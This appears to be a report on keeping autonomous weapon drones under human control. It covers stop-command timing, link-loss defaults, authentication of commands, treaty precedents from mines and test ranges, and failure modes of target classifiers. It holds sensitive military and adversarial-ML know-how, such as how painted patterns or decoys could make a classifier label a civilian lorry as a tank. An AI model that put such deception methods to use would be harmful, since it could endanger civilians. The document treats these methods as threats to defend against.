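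It is also unsafe to assume that the whole chain will work because each step has a time limit. If each of the six steps meets its limit 95% of the time and the delays are unrelated, all six meet their limits only about 74% of the time. The true result may be better, because a quick step can make up for a slow one, or worse, because smoke can slow both noticing and deciding. Testers should therefore time the chain from end to end.

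### What published response times suggest

The four seconds for noticing and five for deciding are guesses. The largest body of measurements comes from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers take to resume control after a request. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds, while the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers who faced no danger varied even more, taking between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in a 2017 study cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026).

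If noticing and deciding take 2.72 seconds instead of the assumed nine, the drone's chain shrinks to 4.3 seconds. If they take 16.30 seconds, the time of the slowest driver in the earlier experiment, the chain grows to 17.9 seconds and the stop comes too late. The same drone can therefore look easy or impossible to stop in time, depending on which published figure its manufacturer quotes.

None of these studies quite matches the supervisor's task, because most of the drivers already knew what to do and were responding to a signal that told them to act. The drone's supervisor gets no such signal. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft recognition experiment, which allowed participants up to 10 seconds, is a closer match. A supervisor who took 10 seconds to decide would need 15.6 seconds in total, leaving 0.65 seconds to spare.

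The nearest equivalent on the road is a fault that triggers no alarm. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) tested 32 people in a simulator in which the car failed to follow a bend and moved into the oncoming lane. Their steering reactions were quick, at 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, but none of them stayed in the lane. In a second scenario the car braked for no reason, and drivers could override it by pressing the accelerator. Twenty-five failed to do so, although half the group had been given the kind of information about the system that a car manual would contain. Pressing the accelerator to cancel braking is an unfamiliar response, and supervisors would probably have similar trouble with a weapon whose stop command takes an unfamiliar series of actions. The table allows half a second for sending the command,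 which assumes that the supervisor can find the control without thinking.

In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, drivers took longer to react when the car drifted more slowly, so the time a person needs depends partly on the time available. An extra five seconds may give the supervisor only two or three seconds of margin, because people use some of the extra time to wait and see. An army also can't apply response times from a trial of a fast weapon to a slow one, or the reverse. Mole and colleagues recommend measuring the margin, which is the time left when the person acts. For the drone, testers could record how far it was from the 150 m limit when each stop took effect.

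How quickly people react is also a poor guide to how well they react. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. A standard that rewarded supervisors for pressing the button quickly would encourage them to stop attacks even on real tanks.

The danger can keep growing after the person has acted. Wang and Zhou studied 2,031 real cases in which a driver took over from the automation while the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the car came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. A weapons tester should therefore measure the time until the drone has turned away, not until the supervisor presses the button.

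Link delays depend on the route. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km above the equator, so video relayed through it at the speed of light takes at least 0.24 seconds to arrive, and the stop command takes as long to return. That leaves at most 0.06 of the 0.3 seconds assumed for transmission in which to compress and encrypt the video. A direct radio link over a few kilometres avoids this delay, though jamming may slow or cut the link.

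### A missile approaching a ship

Suppose a ship's radar begins tracking what appears to be a missile 6 km away, approaching at 300 m/s, and the ship's gun has to open fire before the object comes within 2 km. The object covers those 4 km in 13.3 seconds. If it isn't a missile, an officer has at most that long to veto the shot, and the 10.6-second chain from the drone example would leave 2.7 seconds to spare.

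The margin disappears in harder cases. If two objects arrive together and the officer needs nine seconds to examine each, the second veto takes effect after 19.6 seconds. An object twice as fast leaves only 6.7 seconds for a single veto. Holding fire until the object is 2 km away, to give the officer time to judge, also removes the chance to fire early and try again after a miss. Singapore's objection that nobody could intervene meaningfully in air defence is about situations like these.

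Crews therefore supervise the gun by switching automatic fire on and off, instead of supervising individual shots. This changes how much time the officer has. Suppose the radar shows the friendly jet with the broken radio 40 km away, flying towards the ship at 250 m/s, and the gun could fire on it from 6 km. The officer has 136 seconds to switch the gun off. Even an officer who took a minute to notice the jet would have time to ask the air controllers about it.

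Whether this still counts as effective supervision depends on how fast the error develops. With 136 seconds to act, an attentive officer makes it much less likely that the gun will shoot down the jet, which is what effective supervision means. But if the jet comes out from behind a headland 5 km away, it will be within 2 km in 12 seconds, and the gun may fire well before that. The officer can then do very little to protect the jet, and its safety depends on limits that someone set beforehand, such as a sector in which the gun may not fire.

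Switching the gun off must also be a realistic option. If a missile approaches at the same time as the jet, switching the gun off to save the jet would leave the ship undefended, and the officer might reasonably refuse. Trials should include this case, because having enough time to switch the gun off won't protect the jet if doing so is too dangerous for the ship.

An officer who switches the gun on at the start of a watch, does something else, and switches it off at the end is limiting how long it operates, not supervising it, and a state should report this as a limit on duration. Testers could check for supervision by sending simulated friendly aircraft towards the ship at random times, with and without an officer at the console, and comparing how many the gun fires at.

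### The ten seconds in the rules for cars

Regulators have already set numerical requirements for a similar problem. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane by themselves at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties. When the system can't continue, it asks the driver to take over.

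The regulation's general rule is about as vague as the CCW drafts, since the request must leave "sufficient time" for a safe handover. But the detailed rules require the car to make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a safe stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins, unless it has a severe failure.

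For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop by itself before reaching them. A car that holds 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal maximum for such a stop, needs about 19 seconds and 520 m. The regulation never defines "sufficient time", but its rules can be used to calculate a specific figure for each situation.

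The car must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond, although some drivers in the 2017 study needed more than twice as long. This minimum is acceptable because the car stops automatically if the driver doesn't respond. If a drone's supervisor does nothing for ten seconds, the drone attacks. Ten seconds would therefore not be a safe limit in a weapons standard that didn't also require an automatic stop.

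A drone could work like the car if it asked for confirmation before each dive and broke off without an answer, but it would then no longer be an autonomous weapon. Another rule in Regulation 157 would be easier to borrow. The car must keep checking that the driver is available, based on at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a movement of the controls. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warnings it asks the driver to take over. A console could similarly check that someone is at the screen and has recently looked at each drone, and the drones could hold off further attacks when nobody has. This would detect an absent supervisor, but not one who mistakes a harvester for a tank.

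The comparison fails when the machine doesn't detect that it needs help. The car makes its request because it has detected a failure or a situation it can't handle, while the drone's software has classified the harvester as a tank with high confidence. Newer rules for cars may be more relevant because they don't assume a driver who can take over. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the UN forum responsible for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, with a shared method for validating the vehicles.

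### Design choices that buy time

In the earlier example, the supervisor with several drones needs 12 seconds on average to notice a wrong dive. The table shows how often the stop would come in time after various changes, assuming the supervisor glances at each drone every 24 seconds and the other steps still take 6.6 seconds.

| Change | Time budget | Stops in time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
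| None | 16.25 s | 40% | |
| Dive at 30 m/s instead of 40 | 21.7 s | 63% | The drone is easier to shoot down |
| Show the chosen target 5 s before the dive | 21.25 s | 61% | The drone must choose from further away |
| Arm the warhead 60 m from the target, so that a stop command can prevent an explosion until then | 18.5 s | 50% | An unarmed drone still crashes into the harvester |
| All three changes | 29.7 s | 96% | All of the above |
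| Fewer drones, so that the supervisor glances at each every 8 s | 16.25 s | 100% | More soldiers |

The first three changes together reach 95%, but none comes close by itself. Giving each supervisor fewer drones shortens the time needed without lengthening the time budget, and in this example it does more than the other three changes combined. The 100% depends on every other step taking exactly as long as assumed, so a real trial would produce a lower figure.

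The gains from a longer time budget would probably also be smaller in practice, because people react more slowly when they have more time. Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers more time than they need improves outcomes up to a point, but that too much extra time worsens them. Drivers may treat very early requests as false alarms. If a drone marked a possible target a minute before every dive and often switched to a different one, its supervisor might likewise stop paying attention to the marks. Showing the target early helps only if the camera can already distinguish a harvester from a tank at that distance.

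During a battle, a commander can change the number of drones per supervisor much more easily than features of the weapon itself, such as a slow dive or a late-arming warhead. An army might approve a drone after testing it with two per supervisor, then give each supervisor eight when it runs short of soldiers. A time limit for stopping an attack therefore means little unless the approval also caps the number of weapons one person may supervise.

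## Ways to stop a weapon, with and without a radio link

The supervisor in the drone example had 16.25 seconds to stop a dive at a harvester, assuming the command reached the drone and the drone then turned away. If an enemy jams the radio link, the command may never arrive. If it does arrive, the drone might turn away, fly home, disarm its warhead or blow itself up, and each response poses a different danger to people on the ground.

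### What each kind of stop leaves behind

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS lists self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation but does not define them. Drafters could borrow definitions from the CCW's protocol on mines, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996). A self-destruction mechanism automatically destroys the munition, and a self-neutralisation mechanism automatically makes it inoperable. Self-deactivation also makes it inoperable, by irreversibly using up a part it needs, such as a battery. Other ways of stopping a weapon normally depend on a person.

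| Way of stopping | Needs a link at that moment? | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Veto before launch | No, the weapon is still with its unit | A weapon that someone can use later |
| Abort in flight | Yes, unless the weapon's software does it | An armed drone that may choose another target |
| Recall | Yes, unless the weapon's software does it | An armed drone flying back over everyone on its route |
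| Disarming | Yes, unless the weapon's software does it | A drone that still crashes, with explosive in the wreck |
| Self-destruction | No | Blast and fragments at that spot, or a live munition if the mechanism fails |
| Self-neutralisation | No | An intact munition that should no longer work |
| Running out of power | No | A munition wherever it came down, possibly still live |

An abort is the weakest of these. If the drone's software mistook one harvester for a tank, it may well do the same with the next, and the supervisor would have another 16 seconds to stop it. A useful abort command would also suspend further attacks until the supervisor allows them again.

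Disarming a drone prevents the explosion but not the impact. A drone that hits something at 40 m/s hits it as hard as if it had fallen from about 80 m. Cutting the motor doesn't stop the drone immediately either. A drone cruising at that speed 300 m up would travel roughly another 300 m before it landed, ignoring air resistance, so a supervisor who cuts the motor over an empty field could drop the drone on the village beyond it.

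The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), usually called RCC 319, is the standard American test ranges use for ending the flight of missiles and drones that go astray. It requires that termination be irrevocable and that the debris not endanger any protected area, even in the worst wind expected. A weapons standard that requires only that a weapon "can be deactivated" would not address where the debris falls.

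Running out of power is safer for mines than for drones. A mine with an electric fuze cannot fire once its battery is flat. A drone with a flat battery falls, and if its fuze has a separate source of power, or needs none, the warhead may explode on landing. An army should therefore count an empty battery as deactivation only if it has shown that the fuze stops working before the drone comes down.

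A munition that has neutralised itself may look exactly like one that has not. A farmer who finds it may carry it out of the field, and clearance teams have to treat it as live. The mine protocol partly addresses this by requiring armies to record the number, type, estimated location and self-destruction times of the mines they scatter from a distance. An army could keep a similar record of where each drone with no confirmed strike probably came down.

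### Jamming and the stop command

Aborting, recalling or disarming a drone in flight normally takes a radio link, and armed forces in Ukraine have added autonomy to drones largely because they cannot count on one. In an ordinary remote-controlled attack, a person steers the drone all the way to impact, and the drone crashes if jamming cuts the signal (Breaking Defense, 2025). With terminal guidance, the operator marks a target in the drone's camera picture, and software steers the last 100 to 1,000 m even if the signal is lost.

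Only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine contracted for in 2024 definitely used AI guidance, according to research by Kateryna Bondar that Breaking Defense reported. Her report for CSIS, an American think tank, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes software modules that manufacturers can add to different drones for navigation, target recognition and the final approach. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that such drones still generally needed an operator and some communication.

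Terminal guidance has spread quickly since then. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, dates its large-scale use to 2025 on small short-range attack drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) lists guidance modules that keep drones effective under jamming among the industry's priorities, but adds that a person still mostly stays in the loop. *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, by Horowitz, the co-author of the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, also links the move to greater autonomy with Russian jamming.

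A weapon's own manoeuvres can break its link, even without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave the example of the Hornet, a strike drone linked to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. Steep dives and sharp manoeuvres sometimes break the connection because the antenna loses the satellite, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which cites an interview with Business Insider. The harvester's supervisor needs to send the stop command during the dive, so a trial that tested the command only in level flight would miss this problem.

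In all these cases a person picked the target, so the drones are not autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition, but they still show how an operator could lose the ability to stop a weapon. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that jamming no longer works once a drone has locked on and is flying the last few hundred metres by itself. If the drone no longer receives signals at that stage, its own operator cannot stop it either, even after realising that the supposed lorry is an ambulance.

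A Russian example is closer to an autonomous weapon. Litnarovych (2026) reports in *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* that Ukrainian investigators found a Molniya strike drone carrying a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, took this to mean that navigation, target acquisition and attack are all becoming autonomous. The evidence is one wreck, examined by one side in the war. If he is right, the Molniya has no receiver, so no stop command could reach it even without jamming.

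Armies can also protect the link. The Strategist, an Australian security publication, reports that Russia was the first to use drones controlled through fibre-optic cable at scale, and has since invested in mesh networks, in which nearby drones pass the signal to one another. Cable is immune to radio jamming, so a supervisor can still see the drone's video and send a stop command, but the cable can snag and it limits the drone's range.

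A stop command is also much harder to jam than video, because it is so short that a transmitter can send it slowly and repeat it on many frequencies. A drone could therefore lose its video link and still receive the command. A supervisor who could still stop the drone but no longer see its video would need a standing instruction, such as to stop any dive that began after the video was lost.

### What the weapon does when the link fails

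Because any radio link can fail, the manufacturer has to decide in advance what the drone will do without one. Most choices are variations on four default behaviours.

| Default | Link lost during the search | Link lost during a dive | What jamming achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Keeps choosing and attacking targets, unsupervised | Strikes, rightly or wrongly | Removes the supervisor but not the drone |
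| Abort | Ends the mission and disarms or destroys itself | Breaks off, if it is not too close | Defeats the drone |
| Loiter | Circles without attacking and waits for the link | Climbs away, then circles | Delays the attack until the battery runs low |
| Return | Flies home by its own navigation | Climbs away, then flies home | Sends the drone home, perhaps showing the enemy where it came from |

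Loitering only postpones the decision, because a drone that circles until its battery is nearly empty needs another default for that moment.

Whether a weapon continues or aborts when it loses its link has a large effect on how well supervision works. Suppose an army's drones would make 10,000 attacks, 50 of them on the wrong target, and jamming cuts the link in 40% of all dives. With a working link, supervisors stop 95% of wrong attacks in time. If the drones continue when the link fails, supervisors can affect only 30 of the 50 wrong attacks. They stop 95% of those, which is 57% of all wrong attacks. On a test range without jamming, they would have stopped 95%.

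If the drones abort instead, the other 20 wrong attacks also end, and the share stopped rises to 97%. But the drones also break off 3,980 correct attacks, or 199 for every wrong one prevented. Few commanders would accept that, which explains why Ukrainian units value drones that continue their attack. The ratio depends on how often the software is wrong. If one attack in ten were on the wrong target, the drones would break off only nine correct attacks for each wrong one, so a state could reasonably require drones to abort near a village and let them continue over a front line that civilians have left.

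A more precise rule would let a drone finish an attack it has already shown its supervisor, but not choose new targets without a link. If the supervisor watched the drone choose a tank and the link failed two seconds later, continuing is defensible because someone has checked the choice, which is not the case if the link failed first. This rule would allow most of the terminal guidance now in use in Ukraine, but not a Molniya that works as Beskrestnov describes. Armies would have to give up unsupervised searches in jammed areas, which are one of the main things they want from autonomous weapons.

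The drone must also detect that the link is lost. RCC 319 describes a common method, in which the ground station sends a regular signal and a timer on board starts whenever the signal stops. If the signal returns, the timer resets, and if the time runs out, the vehicle ends its own flight. Under the standard, the timer's length depends on the vehicle's performance.

For the diving drone, the timer uses up part of the time left to turn away. If the link fails ten seconds into the dive, the drone has 6.25 seconds before it is too close to turn away, and it needs 0.3 seconds to respond, so a timer longer than about six seconds would run out too late. A half-second timer would be safe for the harvester but might abort good attacks each time a steep dive briefly hid the satellite. The manufacturer can ease this conflict by fitting a second antenna, which costs money, or by making the dive shallower,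 which makes the drone easier to shoot down.

A regular signal of this kind proves only that the link works, because the ground station would keep sending it even if the supervisor had fallen asleep.

### Making sure a stop command is genuine

An enemy who could imitate the stop command could switch off a whole fleet, so the drone has to authenticate the command, or check that it comes from its own side. To do this, the console and the drone can share a secret key. The console uses the key to compute a short code from each message, the drone repeats the computation, and it obeys only if the codes match. A counter or time stamp in the message lets the drone reject a genuine command that an enemy has recorded and replayed.

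Every such check can also reject a genuine command, for instance because someone loaded the wrong key or the drone's clock has drifted. A stop command rejected this way is as bad for the harvester as a jammed one, and trials should count the two the same way.

How strict the check needs to be depends on what the drone does by default when it loses its link. If it aborts, an enemy with a jammer can already make it abort and gains little by forging a stop command. If it continues, a forged stop command is much more useful to the enemy, so the check matters more. Recall needs the strictest protection, because a forged recall might send an armed drone to a place the enemy chooses.

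Range safety systems use a simpler precaution, in which the receiver accepts a command to terminate only after a valid command to arm. Requiring both commands makes it unlikely that a stray signal will end a flight, but it would not stop an opponent who knew the sequence.

### Limits in place of a live command

When no stop command can reach the weapon, limits set beforehand on its area, duration and number of attacks must constrain it instead. Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, was a favourable case for such limits. Ukraine hid drones in lorries, launched them near Russian air bases and said they hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine also said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to follow a route planned in advance, and that their warheads armed automatically on finding a target. Few civilian objects on a military airfield resemble a bomber, and parked bombers don't move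 away and leave civilian vehicles in their place, so the choice of area provided much of the protection that would otherwise have depended on a supervisor.

A public road is much harder, because the people on it change. Suppose a commander checks the road, sees only tanks and launches a drone that searches for 40 minutes. A lorry full of fleeing families, travelling at 60 km/h, could reach the road from 40 km away before the drone has finished. To rule this out, the commander would need to know what is moving within 40 km, an area of about 5,000 km². If the drone searched for ten minutes, the distance would fall to 10 km and the area to about 300 km², a sixteenth as large. Any delay between the check and the launch adds to the time in this calculation.

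This gives states one way to set a number for the duration limit. The limit should be no longer than the time for which the commander's information about the area, including vehicles that could enter it, remains accurate.

Jamming cannot affect a clock or a counter, because they need nothing from outside the drone. An area limit is less dependable because it works only if the drone can determine its position, and jammers interfere with satellite navigation as well as radio links. According to UNIAN, some Ukrainian drones instead find their position by comparing their camera images with stored satellite maps. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that on a 200 km flight without contact, a system error could lead a drone to endanger civilians or friendly troops.

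RCC 319 requires a rocket or missile that ends its own flight when it breaks preset rules to have at least two independent sources of tracking data. No gap in that data, expected or not, may last more than three seconds. A drone at 40 m/s covers 120 m in that time, so an army that adopted the same limit for drones would have to set the programmed boundary at least 120 m inside the real one. It would also have to program the drone to end its mission if it lost its position for more than three seconds.

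Limits set before launch cannot take account of what happens afterwards. If the two sides agree a ceasefire in the tenth minute of a 40-minute search, a drone without a receiver will go on attacking for another 30 minutes. The same is true if the tanks' crews surrender or a column of refugees turns onto the road. The commander still has a duty to call off the attack but has no means of doing so. For a weapon without a link, the duration limit is therefore also the longest time it can go on attacking after the commander learns that it should stop. An army that claims such a drone can be deactivated "in a timely manner" is claiming that a delay of up to 40 minutes is timely.

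### Mines and torpedoes

States have put numbers on this sort of claim before. Article I of Hague Convention VIII of 1907 (in the text published by the U.S. State Department) prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless if they miss their target.

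The hour runs from the loss of control, which is also the right starting point for a weapon that has lost its link. But an hour suited a slow weapon. A mine drifting at 3 km/h can travel only 3 km before it becomes harmless, while a drone that flies for 40 minutes could keep attacking until its battery ran out and still comply. The torpedo rule sets no time limit and doesn't need one, as long as the torpedo's mechanism can detect a miss, for example by running past its expected range. The rule would not catch the equivalent of the harvester, because a strike on the wrong ship is still a hit.

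The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the treaty has not strictly applied in any war since 1907 and does not cover modern influence mines, which ships set off without touching them. It also finds that the treaty nevertheless shaped customary law on sea mines. A standard for autonomous weapons would become outdated less quickly if it were tied to what the weapon does, rather than to one kind of fuze as the treaty was.

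The CCW's amended mine protocol is more exact. It has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. For anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, such as by artillery or aircraft, the rules are:

| Requirement | Deadline, counted from when the mine is laid | Share that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | 30 days | 10% |
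| Self-destruction plus back-up self-deactivation | 120 days | 1 in 1,000 |

Out of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days, but no more than 10 after 120 days. If self-destruction fails as often as the rule allows, the back-up must therefore disable at least 99% of the remaining mines. The rule is a useful model because it sets a deadline, a starting point and a permitted failure rate, and because it requires two mechanisms, whereas the "and/or" in the draft on autonomous weapons would allow just one. The rule does not specify how many mines a state must test to show compliance.

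The same protocol also covers other remotely delivered mines, chiefly those aimed at vehicles, but sets no numerical limits for them. Such mines must, "to the extent feasible", have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up, so that they stop working once they no longer serve their military purpose. The United States modelled the wording it proposed in September 2026 on this rule. A state can hardly check whether another state's mine still serves a purpose, though it can check whether more than one mine in a thousand still works on day 120.

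Armies also need not meet the figures if they guard the mines. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand need not self-destruct if they lie in a marked, fenced area that soldiers monitor, and if the army clears them before it leaves. One type, which throws its fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, may go without the fence for up to 72 hours if it is right beside the unit that laid it and soldiers keep civilians away. Under these conditions, live supervision and automatic shutdown can replace each other. A standard for drones could similarly let an army leave out strict timers only while a supervisor has a working link and a view of the area.

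Armies that already owned older mines could delay compliance for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force. Belarus invoked that clause in 2004, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Armies with large stocks of drones will probably ask for a similar delay, and a fixed end date is better than an indefinite exemption.

### Flight termination on test ranges

RCC 319 is the closest precedent for stopping a weapon mid-mission. It applies to test flights where the range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs a termination system. The system must end the flight before the vehicle endangers a protected area, and the time limits are derived from that requirement. A delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the start of the command and the termination is acceptable for most ranges. This limit covers only the machinery, so ranges must add tracking delays and the safety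 officer's reaction time, as in the rules for rocket launches.

In the harvester example, sending the command and waiting for the drone to respond took 0.8 seconds. Meeting the 250-millisecond figure would cut this by 0.55 seconds, or 22 m of the dive. That would help, but the supervisor's nine seconds of noticing and deciding would still take up most of the available time.

The reliability requirement is stricter, at a predicted 0.999 or higher with 95% confidence. Showing this by trials alone would take about 3,000 terminations in a row without a failure. Instead, the requirement counts as met if the manufacturer follows the standard's design rules, tests the components and checks the whole system before flight. The standard also normally requires enough duplication that no single fault can disable the system, and a failure elsewhere in the vehicle must not stop it from working. An autonomous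 weapon whose stop command passes through the computer that chose the harvester as its target would fall short of this, because one software fault could cause both the wrong attack and the failure to stop it.

The cost of duplicate receivers and batteries is easier to justify on a missile worth millions than on a drone that an army buys by the hundred thousand. The standard allows systems on small vehicles to share parts, with approval case by case. A cheaper design might remain independent without the duplicate parts, using a single separate receiver wired directly to the fuze.

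Test ranges also have advantages that armies lack. Nobody is trying to jam the command, and the protected areas are places on a map, which a computer can compare with the vehicle's position. An onboard system of this kind could keep the drone away from a village. Keeping it off a harvester, which has no fixed coordinates, would take a person or better recognition software.

One feature of the test ranges would transfer to weapons at almost no cost. Range safety staff, rather than the people who run the test, control the termination system. The same office decides whether a developer may depart from a requirement, based on evidence that the alternative is equally safe. Unlike a range safety officer, an officer whose unit is counting destroyed tanks has a reason to let a doubtful dive continue.

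## What changes when the weapon uses machine learning

An onboard computer can keep a drone away from a village by comparing the drone's position with a map. But whether the drone attacks a combine harvester depends on its image classifier, which is trained on pictures and doesn't follow rules an officer could read. Such a weapon is harder to supervise than the ship's gun, partly because its errors often look the same on the console as its correct decisions.

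### How a picture becomes "tank, 94%"

The camera delivers a picture as a grid of numbers. Software picks out the part that seems to contain an object, and the classifier puts that part through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers that engineers adjusted during training. The layers reduce the picture to a list of measurements, called features, from which the last layer computes one raw score for each label.

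A classifier with three labels (tank, lorry and car) might give a picture of the harvester raw scores of 5, 2 and 1. A common formula, softmax, turns these scores into percentages by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. The results are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so the console shows "tank, 94%".

The percentages always add up to 100, so the harvester gets one of the three labels even though none fits. The formula also uses only the differences between the raw scores. If the harvester looked so unlike the training pictures that its scores were −5, −8 and −9, the console would still show 94%.

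A tank score of 94% is a probability only if 94 of every 100 objects with that score are tanks. Engineers can rescale the scores until this is true for a chosen set of pictures, which they call calibration, but it may not stay true elsewhere. Suppose 95% of tanks and 2% of farm vehicles get a tank score above 90%. In a trial with 500 of each, 475 tanks and 10 farm vehicles would score that high, so 98% of the high-scoring objects would be tanks. On a road with 20 tanks and 980 farm vehicles, 19 tanks and about 20 farm vehicles would score that high, so only about half would be tanks.

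The classifier is equally good in both places, and no single picture on the road is unusual. But a rule that the drone may attack only when the score is above 90% would be far more dangerous on the road. A commander needs an estimate of how much of the traffic is military to know what a score means.

### Unfamiliar conditions and unfamiliar objects

Snow, smoke, a low sun or a different camera can make pictures differ from those the classifier was trained on, which engineers call distribution shift. The software does the same arithmetic on every picture, so the console still shows a box, a label and a percentage, with no warning. A supervisor can see that it is snowing but may not know that the training pictures contained no snow.

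Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, developed a way to measure the effect on aerial images. They simulated similar scenes in six sets of weather conditions and provided six object detectors, programs that find and label objects in a picture. They tested the detectors on their own training data and on mixed-weather images that differed significantly from it, then repeated the tests with error-detection techniques added. An army could copy this design, since a commander would learn more about a new region from the drop in performance between familiar and mixed weather than from one overall accuracy figure. But simulations cover only the changes that their designers thought to include.

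The gap between civilian and military images can be even wider. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) warns that models trained on civilian datasets may perform poorly in military use. It tests eight ready-made detectors, six from the YOLO family and two from DETR, on a new military dataset from a European Defence Fund project. The tests cover aerial and ground views and objects of different sizes.

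How large an object appears in the image matters a great deal for the diving drone. Without zoom, a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view would show an 8 m harvester about 17 pixels wide from 800 m, where the dive begins. At 150 m, the last point where the drone can turn away, the harvester would be about 89 pixels wide. A trial on large, clear pictures would be a poor test of a choice made from 17 pixels, and the supervisor would see no more detail than the software did.

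The main countermeasure is to limit the drone to conditions that its training and trials covered, stated in terms a commander can check, such as no snow and at least 2 km of visibility. Better data also help. Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states should prevent bias in data sets "as much as possible", and a data set with thousands of tanks and hardly any harvesters would count as biased. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine argued in September 2026 that this "should" ought to become "must" because it considers reducing bias part of the legal duty to take precautions.

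Engineers can add more training data and more labels, such as "harvester" or "other", but some objects will always be missing. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, cited in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), found high-confidence predictions for images that people cannot recognise. An alert triggered by a low confidence score would miss such errors.

### Deception

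An enemy can exploit the same weaknesses. A pattern painted on a tank might hide it from the software, in which case the attacker would miss a target but civilians wouldn't be endangered. Making the software classify a civilian lorry as a tank is more dangerous, and an enemy might do it to get the attacker blamed for the strike. The pattern could look like dirt or a faded advertisement, so the supervisor would see an ordinary lorry labelled "tank" and would have to overrule a high-confidence classification.

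An inflatable tank may fool the supervisor as well as the weapon. A second sensor that measures something else, such as engine heat, makes both tricks harder. Testers should include people whose job is to deceive the weapon, since a trial with only genuine vehicles would not expose these errors.

### The same error in every drone

Drones that share a classifier tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same kind of object, whereas two soldiers who confuse harvesters with tanks will probably do so on different occasions. If 200 drones share a classifier that confuses one model of harvester with a tank, and 20 of them meet that model during the harvest, most or all of the 20 may attack.

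Requiring two drones to agree before either attacks would not help much if both run the same software. If each misidentified one harvester in 100 and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about only one in 10,000. But drones with identical software and nearly identical pictures make mostly the same errors, so the rate stays close to one in 100. For the check to be useful, the second drone's classifier must be trained on different data, and even then the two may share errors if both sets of training pictures leave out the same things.

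Ten supervisors who each watched two of those 20 drones would see only one or two odd attacks, and none of them would see the pattern. Units would have to report doubtful attacks quickly to one office with the authority to suspend attacks on that type of target for the whole fleet. But an enemy could use a few good decoys to provoke a suspension, so the office would also need to be able to lift it quickly.

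### Retraining

Manufacturers retrain classifiers to add new vehicles or correct known errors, but retraining can introduce new errors. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 1,000 test pictures wrong and the new version gets 12 wrong. The new version may have corrected 13 errors and introduced 5, and one of those 5 could be a harvester that the old version recognised.

An update can change the mistakes the software makes while the console looks the same. Supervisors who practised on the old version will then expect the wrong mistakes, and a better overall score may make them trust the software more. They need to know which version a drone carries and see examples of its new errors before they supervise it. Manufacturers could also test each update on a fixed set of pictures, including harvesters and ambulances, and withhold any update that mislabels one of them. A large enough change should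 lead to a new legal review.

### A separate check on each picture

A classifier doesn't signal when a picture is unusual, so engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate check that watches for unusual inputs and triggers a safe response. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* applies such monitors to aircraft that use cameras to help them land. On the drone, a monitor would work in four steps.

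1. Measure how unusual the picture is. One method compares its features with those of the most similar training pictures, and a large distance means that the drone has seen nothing like it.
2. Compare the result with a threshold that engineers set beforehand.
3. If the result is above the threshold, switch to a simple fallback that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as breaking off, climbing and holding fire.
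4. Inform the supervisor, with the picture and the reason for the alarm.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* and *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) both cite the nearest-neighbour method in the first step. The latter also draws on work from MSTAR, a programme for recognising military targets. Another method, based on "energy", uses the raw scores before softmax converts them, and takes the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by. This gives about 5.1 for the harvester with scores of 5, 2 and 1, and about −4.9 for the one with −5, −8 and −9. The console shows 94% for both, but the energy method would mark the second as strange.

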